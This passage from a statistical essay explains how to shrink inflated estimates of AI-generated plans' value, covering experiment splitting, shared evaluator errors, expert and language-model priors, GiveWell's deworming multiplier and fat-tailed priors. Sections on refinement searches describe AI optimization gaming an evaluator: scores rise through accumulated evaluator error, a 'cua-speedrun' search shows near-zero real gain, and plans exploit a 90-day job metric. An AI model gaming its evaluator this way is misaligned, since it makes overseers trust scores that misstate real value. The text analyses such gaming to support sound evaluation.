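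Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that the simple formula also needs the same σ for every plan. A pool that mixes familiar and novel plans doesn't meet that condition. Azevedo and colleagues describe an alternative, finding the distribution of true values that makes the observed estimates most probable. This method can use a separate σ for each plan, but someone still has to supply each σ.

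### Splitting the evidence on each plan

Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, learn the weight without knowing σ in advance. They randomly divide the users in each experiment into two parts and estimate the effect in each. They then fit a model that predicts the second estimate, V₂, from the first, V₁. Because V₂ equals the true value μ plus an error that averages zero and is independent of V₁, the best prediction of V₂ is also the best prediction of μ.

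With equal halves and a straight line, the slope s is the weight for an estimate based on half of the evidence. An estimate based on all of it deserves more weight. In the normal model, the full weight is

2s / (1 + s)

Suppose an organisation has tried each of the forty plans on a random sample of people, and splits each sample in half. If σ for the full sample is 50, the slope from regressing one half's estimates on the other's should be about 0.67, which implies a weight of 0.8 on the full-sample estimates. If σ is 100, the slope should be about 0.11 and the weight 0.2. With forty plans, the standard error of the slope is between 0.12 and 0.16, so the split would usually distinguish these two cases, which the spread of the estimates couldn't.

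Coey and Cunningham tested the approach on 226 experiments with Facebook's News Feed, using a third part of the data to stand in for the true effects. Its squared prediction error was 44% lower than that of the raw estimates, 18% lower than that of James–Stein and 13% lower than that of Tweedie's formula. Most of the advantage came from using a change's effects on other measures as extra predictors. An analyst of AI-generated plans could likewise add an evaluator's separate scores for cost or feasibility as predictors.

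Splitting also reveals the optimizer's curse without requiring the true values. Deng and colleagues split each of 1,026 experiments in half and selected the 168 whose first half showed a fairly strong effect. Effects were systematically smaller in the second halves, and the drop was larger for experiments with fewer users.

If an analyst splits the data to choose between correction methods, the comparison shows how the methods perform on only part of the data. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) found in simulations of 5,000 experiments that such comparisons give biased estimates of performance on the full data. Putting more data in the first part of the split reduces the bias but makes the comparison noisier.

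This method depends on the two halves having independent errors. Random samples of users have independent sampling errors, but two readings of the same plan by the same language model don't. Any error specific to the plan recurs in both readings, so the regression treats it as part of the plan's true value. Suppose τ is 50, σ is 100, and the noise between readings has an SD of 20. The slope between two readings is then 0.97, but the correct weight is 0.2.

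Using two different models helps only partly. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 for leading models' choices between responses. If the errors in the two models' scores were correlated that strongly, the slope in this example would be 0.65, still more than three times the right weight. A split can be trusted only for errors that it makes independent. For example, comparing two halves of a 48-hour trial can't show whether the effect lasts for a year.

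### Errors that every candidate shares

If the evaluator overrates every plan by the same amount, the estimates rise but their spread stays the same. Suppose the forty estimates average 300 instead of 0, with the same variance as before. The plans may be worth 300 on average, or they may be worth nothing on average and the evaluator may add 300 to each. The average estimate equals m only if the evaluator's errors average zero over the pool.

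Shrinking towards the pool's own average keeps all of the shared error, however strong the shrinkage. Suppose the true mean is 0, the shared error is 300 and the top estimate is 550.

| | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking towards the pool average of 300 | 500 | 350 |
| Shrinking towards an outside mean of 0 | 440 | 110 |
| Right answer, after subtracting the shared error | 200 | 50 |

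Shrinking towards the pool average leaves the full shared error of 300 in the corrected value, whereas an outside prior mean leaves only α times that error, which is small when shrinkage is strong. It is therefore often better to take τ from the pool and m from outside it, for example from earlier AI proposals that people carried out. In the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers gave the 24 AI ideas an average effectiveness score of 6.00 before anyone tried them and 4.13 afterwards. An analyst with only the first scores who used the pool average would have shrunk every idea towards 6.00.

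Shared error also affects which σ to subtract. In the earlier example of a test with hidden outcomes, the evaluator's errors averaged +60 with an SD of 120, for a typical size of 134. An analyst who subtracts 134² from a pool variance of 20,000 gets a τ of 45. But the shared 60 adds nothing to the spread of the pool, so the analyst should subtract 120², which gives a τ of 75 and raises the weight from 0.10 to 0.28.

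Some errors affect only part of the pool. If ten plans depend on the same guess about fuel prices, their estimates rise or fall together. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that two earlier corrections for selection, one based on Tweedie's formula, assume independent estimates. An analyst learns little more about the spread of true values from forty variations on four ideas than from four plans. The retraining described earlier narrowed one model's ideas in much this way.

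### When plans are interchangeable

Empirical Bayes treats the candidates as interchangeable, so before seeing the estimates, the analyst should have no reason to expect any particular plan to be better than the rest or its estimate to err in a particular direction. Walters illustrates this requirement with an absurd case in which an economist shrinks three estimates towards their average: how people respond to wages, the return to schooling, and the link between parents' and children's incomes. The average can be calculated, but it has no meaning. Deng and colleagues report a milder doubt among experimenters, who sometimes question whether past experiments can represent the feature they are testing now.

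Pools of AI-generated plans often mix types. Differences in σ alone are not a problem, because each plan can have its own weight, but Walters warns that the standard correction may perform poorly when true value is related to σ. Suppose half of the pool is familiar plans with a σ of 50 and an average true value of 100, and the other half is novel plans with a σ of 200 and an average true value of −100. Within each half, τ is 100. Treating the pool as one group gives a mean of 0 and a τ of 141, so a novel plan with an estimate of 600 gets a corrected value of 200. Treating the novel plans as a separate group gives the same plan a corrected value of 40.

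The pool must also include discarded plans. Suppose an AI generates 1,000 candidates with the same mean and variance as in the first example, and passes on only the top 40. Their estimates will average about 241, with an SD of about 41. If σ is 50, the estimates vary less than they would from the evaluator's errors alone, so the formula sets τ to zero and corrects every survivor's estimate to 241, but their true values average 193. If σ is 100, the formula gives the same answer, but the true average is 48. An analyst who receives a shortlist should ask for the scores of every plan on the long list.

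### When a search has refined the plans

AI systems often revise a plan many times, keeping each change that raises the evaluator's score. This breaks the assumption more seriously than a mixed pool does, because a change can raise the score either by improving the plan or by increasing the evaluator's error.

Suppose each revision changes the true value by a random amount with an SD of 10 and the evaluator's error by a random amount with an SD of 20. Both amounts are normal, independent and zero on average. By the same reasoning that gives α, the average share of any increase in the score that reflects a better plan is

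10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

When revisions have raised a plan's score by 300, the plan is about 60 better on average, and the evaluator overrates it by about 240 more than before. Further revisions add to both figures, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. In the *cua-speedrun* search described earlier, the share of the score gain that reflected real improvement was about zero.

Suppose the forty plans started with m at 0, τ at 100 and σ at 50. Refinement then raised their scores by 300 on average, with an SD of 100 because some plans were revised more than others. If the increases are unrelated to the starting scores, the final estimates average 300 and have a variance of 22,500. An analyst who doesn't know about the search subtracts the old σ² of 2,500, finds a τ of 141 and a weight of 0.89, and corrects an estimate of 600 to 567. In fact the plans are worth 60 on average and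 the right slope is 0.53, so a plan with an estimate of 600 is worth about 220.

The extra spread in the scores comes mostly from differences in accumulated error, but the formula counts all of it as real differences between plans. So the more the search has optimized some of the plans, the more the analyst trusts the evaluator.

A search can also make the spread too small. If every plan scores near the evaluator's maximum, the estimates might average 600 with an SD of 50. The formula then sets τ to zero and assigns every plan a value of 600. The forty plans may in fact be equally good, or the search may have found the same weakness in the evaluator forty times.

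### Working with first drafts and held-back evidence

One partial repair is to estimate the prior from the plans as they stood before refinement. First drafts are closer to interchangeable, and the search has not yet inflated their scores. The analyst then corrects the first score and the later gain separately:

corrected value = m + α(first score − m) + w × gain

Here w is the share of the gain that is real. In the example, where α is 0.8 and w is 0.2, two plans that both score 600 can have quite different corrected values.

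| First score | Gain from refinement | Final score | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 100 | 500 | 600 | 180 |

The analyst can't estimate w from the pool, but can estimate it by taking a sample of plans and scoring the first and final versions of each with a second evaluator that wasn't used in the search. If scores rose by an average of 300 on the search's own evaluator and 60 on the second, then w is about 60/300, or 0.2. When the two evaluators make similar mistakes, part of the rise in the second one's scores will come from those mistakes, so this estimate of w is usually too high.

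First drafts don't help if the developer trained the AI to score well with the same evaluator, because much of the refinement happened during training and no unrefined version exists.

Another fix is to group plans by search effort, such as the number of revisions, and estimate a separate prior for each group. This stops the analyst from mistaking differences in effort for differences in worth, but the groups are small, which makes the weight imprecise. With ten plans in a group and a variance of 12,500, the weight could be from 0.58 to 0.94 if σ is 50, and from 0 to 0.76 if σ is 100.

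A regression uses the data more efficiently. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses the example of kidney function, which declines with age, to show how to shrink each person's result towards the value expected at that age instead of the overall average. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) similarly extends Tweedie's formula so that the correction can depend on other known features of each case. The number of revisions could be one of those features.

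However, neither grouping nor regression removes the error that the search has built up. If plans with 100 revisions score 300 more on average than first drafts, both methods shrink those plans' scores towards the higher average, which leaves the whole difference in the estimates as if it were real. The analyst still has to multiply that difference by w.

The most reliable fix is to split the evidence in half before the search begins. The search uses only the first half, and the analyst scores the finished plans on the second. The errors in the second half are independent of the search, even if the search heavily exploited chance features of the first half. Regressing the second score on the first therefore gives the right slope for the refined plans, and the average second score replaces the inflated average first score as the estimate of m.

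Splitting the evidence in half works when it consists of many separate trials, test problems or users. The split doesn't protect against flaws that both halves share. If both halves measure whether people have a job after 90 days, a search can find plans that place people in jobs lasting 91 days, and these plans will score well on both.

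## Priors from judgement when there is no record

An analyst may have a single novel plan, with no record of similar proposals and no pool of first drafts, and then has to choose m and τ by judgement. The analyst can ask people who know the field, ask a language model, or rely on a general argument about how changes of this kind tend to turn out.

### Asking experts before they see the estimate

Elicitation is the practice of turning what people believe into a probability distribution, usually by asking for quantiles. The analyst might ask an expert to imagine 100 plans that this AI could propose for raising employment in a city, and to name the values that 5, 50 and 95 of them would fall below. For a normal prior, m is the middle answer and

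τ = (95% quantile − 5% quantile) / 3.29

An expert who answers −165, 0 and 165 has given a prior with mean 0 and SD 100. The question has to be about individual plans, because an expert's range for the average plan will be much narrower.

The expert should answer before seeing the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the expert learns that the novel plan scored 600 and raises the middle answer from 0 to 200. With τ at 100 and σ at 200, the corrected value rises from 120 to 280 because the estimate is counted twice.

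Experts disagree, so the analyst has to pool their answers. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compares two standard ways to do this. Averaging the distributions gives a variance equal to the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Multiplying the distributions adds their precisions (1/τ²). If four experts each give an SD of 80, two with a mean of −60 and two with a mean of 60, averaging gives a pooled SD of 100 and multiplying gives 40.

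| Pooling method | Prior mean | Prior SD | Corrected value, estimate of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| Multiplying | 0 | 40 | 23 |

Multiplying experts' probability distributions is right only if each expert has separate evidence. Experts in one field have mostly read the same papers, so averaging the distributions is safer, and it keeps the experts' disagreement in the prior.

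People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment Alpert and Raiffa published in 1982, students' ranges should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it more than 40% of the time, and still more than 20% of the time after feedback. A range that is too narrow makes τ too small, so the correction is too strong. The analyst can include some questions with known answers and widen an expert's ranges if they miss those answers too often.

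Pooled forecasts can still be informative, as they were in the social-science projects that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied. Reviewers of AI-written prompting ideas did much worse after reading them. This is another reason to ask experts about the class of plans before showing them the plan, since a persuasive text can mislead them just as it can mislead the evaluator.

Expert priors are most defensible when a plan's idea is new but people will carry it out in familiar ways. An experienced official can say, for example, how often programmes of a given size lose their funding. But the upper end of an expert's prior for superhuman plans is close to a guess, because the expert's experience, like the historical record, covers only human projects.

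### How good are language models' priors?

Language models answer elicitation questions in seconds, but their stated ranges have also usually been too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality and pay. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had eleven models forecast 1,000 quantities using a news archive. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for rough estimates from general knowledge.

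| Study | Intended coverage | Actual coverage | Factor by which the SD is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% | 3.4 to 17 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62% to 79% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average | 2.8 |

The last column assumes normal errors. If a model gives a prior SD of 50 and the right figure is 3.4 times as large, the estimate of 600 shrinks to 35 instead of about 252.

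More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting models reason for longer gave no consistent improvement. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage was worst for very large quantities. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and most fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. Model estimates of how good an exceptional plan could be may therefore be unreliable too.

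Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions, with their answers, to work out how much to widen the ranges for the rest, and this brought most of the ranges close to 95% coverage. The method works when new questions resemble the old ones. An analyst can test a model on ordinary plans in the same way, but the same widening may not be enough for a novel plan.

If the same model supplies both τ and σ, its overconfidence may partly cancel out, because the weight depends only on their ratio. If both are a third of the right size, the corrected value is still right and only the remaining uncertainty is too small. But the model may not understate both by the same factor.

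Even a poorly calibrated prior can be better than none. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate averages for narrow groups, such as the weight of adults with a certain combination of illnesses. The models' priors were about as informative as five observations from the group. Combining o4-mini's prior with five observations gave a better estimate than the observations alone in about 70% of cases. However, the models' confidence had little to do with their accuracy.

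Language models seem to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models for priors on what affects heart disease and the strength of concrete. Every model got every direction right, but the priors in which the models expressed most confidence were often too narrow to fit the data.

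In the most careful test, Zou and Liu asked models how strongly each feature of a case, such as the floor area of a house, predicts an outcome such as its price, and then combined the answers with 20 data points. They compared the results with the best standard prior centred on zero. Across 18 outside problems, the model's prior clearly helped on six, made little difference on eight and hurt on four, where it raised errors by 9% to 57%. Most of these results come from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

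When Zou and Liu removed the names of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same prior centred on zero every time. When they kept the names but shuffled the descriptions, the small model's prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. A novel plan written in familiar vocabulary may therefore get the prior for the familiar thing. If an AI describes a new kind of institution as a "job-placement programme", a model may well give it the prior for ordinary job-placement programmes.

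### When one model proposes, scores and supplies the prior

Suppose a model's training data make local suppliers look more reliable than they are, and the model proposes a plan that depends on them. Before the model scores the plan, the analyst asks it what such a plan is usually worth, and it gives 400, with an SD of 100. It then scores the plan at 600, and the analyst believes σ is 200.

The usual formula gives 400 + 0.2 × 200 = 440, with a remaining SD of 89. The prior and the score appear to support each other, but both contain the same mistake about suppliers. The formula requires the error in the score to be independent of the error in the prior guess. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the right weight on the score is

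(τ² − ρτσ) / (τ² + σ² − 2ρτσ)

The weight on the score is 0.2 if there is no correlation, but zero if the correlation is 0.5, because the score is then only the first guess with more noise added. In that case, the analyst has counted one opinion twice and should have kept the first guess of 400, with an SD of 100.

Even 400 may be far too high. If the mistake about suppliers adds 350 to both the guess and the score, it also adds 350 to the corrected value. With an outside prior mean of 0, the mistake would add only 0.2 × 350 = 70. The problem is worse because the model proposed the plan partly because of the same mistake. An analyst could treat the proposal, the score and the prior as three separate signs that the plan is good when all three come from one error.

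Asking the model again does not help. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors in repeated and reworded answers, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. By the formula for correlated judges, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Multiplying the 20 distributions together would wrongly treat them as independent and cut the variance of the prior to a twentieth.

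Switching to another company's model did not help much either, because errors from different companies' models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Much of the overlap arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own instead of the effect they were asked for, with the other features held fixed. After Zou and Liu removed that part of the error, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.78, but they could remove it only because they knew the right answers. Rewording the question did not fix the problem.

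The prior should therefore come from a source that had no part in proposing or scoring the plan, preferably people or a record. If only models are available, the analyst can ask a different one about the general class of plans before anyone generates the plan, so that the plan's text can't be part of the question.

### Why a flat prior corrects nothing

Someone who distrusts all these judgements may prefer a prior that treats every true value as equally likely, which is the limit of the very wide prior described earlier. Because this prior is constant, it drops out of Bayes' rule, so the weight α becomes 1 and the estimate of 600 stays at 600.

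Putting limits on the range hardly changes this. If every value between −10,000 and 10,000 is equally likely, an estimate of 600 with a σ of 200 stays at 600, because the limits are too far away to matter. This prior also implies a 99% chance that the plan gains or loses more than 100. Van Zwet and Gelman (2021) point out in *A Proposal for Informative Default Priors Scaled by the Standard Error* that using a flat prior amounts to assuming that effects are likely to be large, which is often false.

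"Equally likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose a plan is worth something between 1 and 1,000. If all values are equally likely, the average is about 500. If all orders of magnitude are equally likely, so that 1 to 10 has the same chance as 100 to 1,000, the average is about 145. An analyst who knows only the range has no basis for choosing between them.

### Centring on no effect

A common choice is to set m at zero and use τ to express the judgement about how much plans vary. Zero is exactly right in one case, when the alternative is another plan from the same source and the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes the two. Either plan is then equally likely to be the better one, so the expected difference is zero.

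When the alternative is doing nothing, the two options are no longer symmetric, because carrying out a plan has costs. A plan that costs 50 and achieves nothing has a true value of −50, so m should be −50 if plans of its kind typically achieve nothing. It should be zero only if typical benefits roughly equal typical costs.

Setting m to zero still leaves τ to be chosen, and τ usually matters more when the estimate is high. Lowering m from 0 to −50 reduces the novel plan's corrected value from 120 to 80, a much smaller change than doubling τ makes.

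### Default priors scaled to the standard error

Van Zwet and Gelman propose a way to choose τ without judging each case. They define a study's signal-to-noise ratio as its true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate (the SD of the estimate's error). They estimate the distribution of this ratio across a large collection of studies and use that distribution as the prior for a new study.

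Their first collection has 86 replications of psychology experiments. The ratios fit a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one with an SD of 0.7 (57% of cases) and one with an SD of 4.0 (43%). The second has 178 large drug trials at phase 3, the last stage before approval. Its ratios fit the same kind of mixture, with SDs of 1.5 (42%) and 3.5 (58%). With the psychology prior, an estimate 1.5 standard errors above zero shrinks by half. For new problems without a suitable collection, they suggest giving the ratio a standard Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails.

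Van Zwet and Gelman consider it a mistake to think a study is too unusual for any prior, as researchers often do. Knowing only that a study is a phase 3 trial is already informative. Van Zwet and Gelman chose replications and phase 3 trials because such results are likely to be published whatever they show, whereas a collection of published successes would make effects look too large.

Applied to the novel plan's evaluator, with σ at 200, these priors correct much less than the one used so far:

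| Prior | Corrected value, estimate of 200 | Corrected value, estimate of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology replications | 94 | 483 |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 159 | 507 |
| Standard Cauchy | 111 | 457 |
| Normal, mean 0 and SD 100 | 40 | 120 |

The difference arises because the default priors are measured in units of σ. The wide part of the psychology prior has an SD of 4σ, which is 800 here. If the evaluator's errors were twice as large, that SD would be 1,600, so a worse evaluator would lead to a prior that implies more variation among the plans.

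Tying the two together makes sense for planned studies because researchers usually choose a sample just large enough to detect the effect they expect, so effects and standard errors tend to be of similar size. The same reasoning applies to a pilot trial of an AI's plan if the trial's designers chose the sample size this way. It doesn't apply to a score from a language model, because nobody adjusted the model's error to match the plan's likely effect. The method also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and its standard error is known.

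A pilot trial may still be a poor match for the drug trials. Drugs reach phase 3 only after years of earlier tests, while an AI's plan may have passed none. The psychology replications are perhaps a closer match, though the effects they tested had also been reported before.

### Changes to a well-adjusted system

There is also an argument for a prior mean below zero. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg pose the "evolutionary optimality challenge" to proposals for enhancing the human body or mind: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? Evolution has adjusted the body over a very long time, so most simple changes to it probably do harm.

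The geneticist R. A. Fisher had given a geometric version of this idea in 1930, and a simple form of it yields both m and τ. Suppose n settings describe a system, and its value falls with the square of its distance from the best combination. The system is now at distance d from the best point, and someone makes a change of size r in a random direction, at an angle θ to the line leading directly away from the best point. The squared distance goes from d² to

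d² + r² + 2dr cos θ

The change in value is therefore −r² − 2dr cos θ. For random directions, cos θ has an average of zero and a variance of 1/n, so

m = −r² and τ = 2dr / √n

With 25 settings and a distance of 10, this gives:

| Size of the change, r | Prior mean | Prior SD | Chance of an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | −16 | 16 | 16% |
| 10 | −100 | 40 | under 1% |

Random changes do harm on average, however badly adjusted the system is, and the average harm grows with the square of the change's size. If the system is already close to its best point, τ is also small, so even a high estimate should get little weight. The AI research ideas described earlier are consistent with this. The average change made a working training method worse, though the best ones improved it a lot.

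An AI doesn't choose directions at random. The analyst wants to learn how well it chooses, from its record or from the estimate, so assuming random change is a pessimistic starting point for a system that may choose well.

Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of answer that can meet the challenge. Conditions may have changed since humans evolved. For example, a more active brain uses more energy, which was a disadvantage when food was scarce. Evolution favours reproduction, which may differ from what people value. Or evolution may have been unable to reach the improvement, for instance because every intermediate step was harmful.

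These answers also apply to plans. Suppose an AI proposes a new staff rota for a hospital that has refined its rota for years. The new rota might be better because software has removed the paperwork that once made frequent changes difficult, because the old rota suited managers more than patients, or because no person could have searched through millions of possible rotas. The last answer is the natural one for a superhuman plan, and it is convincing if finding the plan required such a search. If any competent manager could have thought of the plan, the fact that the hospital doesn't already use it suggests that it has a hidden drawback or has failed before.

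The argument is weaker for institutions than for bodies, because institutions have had far less time to adapt and often survive while working badly. It also has little force when a plan adds something separate from the existing system. For example, opening a clinic in a town that has none disturbs less than reorganising the town's only hospital. For a novel plan, the analyst should lower m in proportion to how well adjusted the affected system is, and raise it again only if the plan includes a specific answer to the challenge.

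### GiveWell's multiplier for deworming

The charity evaluator GiveWell has explained in detail how it used judgement to discount the estimated effect of treating children for parasitic worms on their later income. The main evidence for this effect is a single trial in Kenya, which found an increase of about 10.9%. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13 and uses about 1.4%.

The multiplier is meant to estimate how much of the trial's effect a perfect repeat would find. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains that GiveWell started from a prior of about 1%, after weighing the ways deworming might affect income, then updated slightly towards the trial. Cohen calls the method informal and acknowledges that it depends on subjective assessments.

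Moving from 1% to 1.4% after a result of 10.9% implies a weight α of only about 0.04, not 0.13, and most of the final figure comes from the prior. Had the trial found 20%, a fixed multiplier of 0.13 would give 2.6%, while the formula would give 1.8%. Cohen also used different multipliers when looking at the three follow-up surveys separately, including 0.07 for an effect of 0.234 and 0.19 for an effect of 0.066 (both effects on a logarithmic scale). The first effect is more than three times the second, but the best guesses were close, at about 1.6% and 1.3%.

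The figure of 0.13 is specific to one trial and one prior, so an analyst can't use it as a general discount for weak evidence. Applying it to an AI's plan and then shrinking the result with a prior would also discount the plan twice for the same doubt.

### The dispute over Chris Smith's essay

Chris Smith, who led much of the work on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, doubts that priors like these solve the problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), Smith accepts that the Bayesian remedy may be excellent for organisations with plenty of past estimates and measured results. But those data don't exist for most charitable causes, and nobody could have collected them for novel ones. The remedy is then what the writer David Chapman calls a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something people don't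 have.

Chris Smith also rejects two ways of choosing a prior when there is no record. The first is to assume that all outcomes are equally likely, which can work for finding a friend who is one block away in an unknown direction, but not for guessing the effect of three times the tested dose of a vitamin. The second is to rely on intuition, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky recommended. Karnofsky also held that an explicit calculation is rarely reasonable. Smith finds this odd, since anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, and suspects that such intuitions are not really priors.

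*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* recommends looking at a plan through several models, testing models where results come quickly, learning more and surveying experts. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay gives the example of deworming in places where infections are light. A sceptic of modelling might ask experts what treatment is worth there instead of extrapolating from the Kenyan trial.

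One commenter replied that every way of reaching a decision rests on unproven assumptions, and that people who avoid numbers still rely on the same intuitions. An explicit prior at least lets others see the assumption and argue with it. The commenter also asked how anyone could adjust for the optimizer's curse without using probability, at least implicitly. Others pointed out that choosing whatever looks good under most models also favours plans that look better than they are because of chance errors.

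Chris Smith is right that a guessed prior does not guarantee that the corrected estimate will be right on average, because the prior may not match the real distribution of true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that such priors will generally be too wide, though overconfident experts may make them too narrow.

An analyst who lacks data should still shrink the estimate. If reasonable people put τ anywhere from 50 to 200 for the novel plan, its estimate of 600 shrinks to between 35 and 300. They disagree widely about the corrected value, but all of them should reject 600. The objection is stronger when the analyst has to choose between plans. The familiar plan in the earlier example had a corrected value of 200, and the novel plan beats it only if τ is above about 141. Judgement alone can't settle whether it is, so the analyst needs to see how the choice changes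 under several priors.

The deworming case also supports, within limits, the critics' claim that an explicit prior can be examined. After criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, another research group, GiveWell allowed for benefits that fade over time and lowered its estimate of the total effect by 10%. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) used its own Bayesian analysis to calculate a separate discount for the same trial. Neither would have been easy if GiveWell had reported only an intuition. But outsiders could check only the reasoning behind the 1% prior, because there was no set of measured outcomes to test the prior against.

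Chris Smith's alternatives are also closer to the Bayesian remedy than they appear in the dispute. An expert survey can supply m and τ, testing a model on cases that resolve quickly measures σ, and learning more reduces σ. Using several models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. An analyst can do all of this and still write down a prior, as long as nobody takes precise arithmetic to mean that we know how good novel plans are.

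## Choosing between thin and fat tails

A record, a pool of candidates or an expert can give the prior a width. For an extreme estimate, the tails of the distributions can matter more than the width, because they determine how quickly very large values become rare. A normal distribution has thin tails, so a value six SDs from the mean practically never occurs, while a fat-tailed distribution produces such values occasionally.

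Suppose true values and evaluation errors are both normal, with mean 0 and SD 100. The weight on the estimate is one half, so an estimate of 600 shrinks to 300. Now suppose one plan in a hundred is a potential breakthrough, whose true value is drawn from a normal distribution with an SD of 1,000. Or suppose the plans are ordinary but one evaluation in a hundred is a gross misjudgement, with an error SD of 1,000.

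| Estimate | Both normal | 1% breakthroughs | 1% gross misjudgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 213 | 187 |
| 600 | 300 | 566 | 34 |
| 800 | 400 | 792 | 8 |

Neither change has much effect on an estimate of 200. At 600, an analyst who allows for breakthroughs keeps nearly all of the estimate, and one who allows for misjudgements discards nearly all of it. A larger SD alone would have a much smaller effect. Breakthroughs raise the overall SD of true values from 100 to 141, but a normal prior with an SD of 141 shrinks the estimate of 600 to 399, and a normal error with an SD of 141 shrinks it to 201.

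### Why an extreme estimate has one cause or two

An estimate of 600 could come from a true value of 300 and an error of 300, or one of the two could be near 600 and the other near zero. If both are normal with a mean of zero and an SD of 100, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely as a value or error of 600 alone. The analyst should therefore split the estimate between value and error in the same proportion, however high it is.

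With fat tails, unlike thin ones, one huge surprise is more likely than two fairly large ones. A very high estimate is therefore probably due almost entirely to the plan's true value or almost entirely to error. If only one of the two has a fat tail, that one is the likely cause.

When the error is normal with variance σ², Tweedie's formula gives the exact posterior mean for an estimate V as V + σ² × s(V), where s(V) is the slope of the log density of estimates at V.

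There is a matching formula for a normal prior and an error of any shape. If h is the density of the error and φ is the normal density with SD τ, the density of estimates is

f(V) = ∫ h(e) φ(V − e − m) de

Differentiating with respect to V multiplies φ by −(V − e − m)/τ². Since V − e is the true value, dividing by f(V) gives s(V) = −(posterior mean − m)/τ², and therefore

posterior mean = m − τ² × s(V)

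When both distributions are normal, the slope steepens in proportion to V − m, and both formulas reduce to the usual weight α. If one distribution instead has a power-law tail, the density of large estimates falls roughly as 1/Vᵏ, so the slope is about −k/V and flattens towards zero as V grows.

| Prior | Error | Corrected value of an extreme estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | m + α(V − m) |
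| Power-law tail | Normal | about V − kσ²/V, which approaches V |
| Normal | Power-law tail | about m + kτ²/V, which approaches m |

With k = 3, m = 0 and σ = τ = 100, an estimate of 1,000 is corrected to about 970 if the prior has the fat tail and to about 30 if the error has it. In the second case, raising the estimate to 2,000 lowers the corrected value to about 15, so the higher estimate is a worse sign.

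An exponential tail is the borderline case between thin and fat tails, because the slope of its log density is constant. If the prior has an exponential tail, the analyst subtracts the same amount from every high estimate. If the error has one, the corrected value levels off as the estimate rises.

The statistician Philip Dawid set out conditions for these results in 1973. When the error has the fatter tail, the posterior for an extreme observation returns to the prior. When the prior has the fatter tail, the prior loses its influence instead. Anthony O'Hagan extended the analysis to several observations in 1979, separating error distributions that lead to rejection of a lone extreme observation from those, like the normal, that never do. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the proofs that followed and warn that the proofs don't cover models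 as complex as those in routine use.

If both tails are equally fat, the conflict between the prior and the estimate stays unresolved. With 1% breakthroughs and 1% gross misjudgements, the estimate of 600 has a corrected value of 300, the same as in the normal model. But the plan is very unlikely to be worth about 300. Its true value has a 47% chance of being 594, give or take 100, and a 47% chance of being around 6. Reporting only the corrected value hides these two possibilities.

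### The Bing prior

Experiments at Bing are the best-documented case of a fat-tailed prior with normal error. Each experiment averages over millions of users, which makes the error in the measured effect close to normal. Azevedo and colleagues describe the true effects with a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose "degrees of freedom" set the fatness of its tails. Fewer degrees mean fatter tails, and at two or below the variance is infinite. Their prior has a mean of −0.0009, a scale of 0.0030 and 1.309 degrees of freedom. A typical standard error is 0.0224, measured, like the mean and scale, in units of a 1% improvement in a key performance metric.

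Two normal priors serve as comparisons for the fat-tailed prior. One has the same mean and scale as the fat-tailed prior, and keeps about 2% of any estimate's distance from the prior mean. The other roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data, and keeps about 40%. The corrected values below come from applying Bayes' rule with each prior.

| Estimated gain | Standard errors above zero | Normal, same scale | Normal, matched variance | Student-t |
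|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.9 | −0.001% | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| 0.05% | 2.2 | 0.000% | 0.019% | 0.008% |
| 0.10% | 4.5 | 0.001% | 0.039% | 0.084% |
| 0.15% | 6.7 | 0.002% | 0.059% | 0.142% |

The Student-t prior shrinks the smallest estimate to about 5% of its original value, the next to 16% and the largest to 95%. Doubling the estimate from 0.05% to 0.10% multiplies the corrected value by ten, because the most likely explanation changes from an ordinary idea with a lucky result to an outstanding idea. A normal prior of any width cannot reproduce this pattern.

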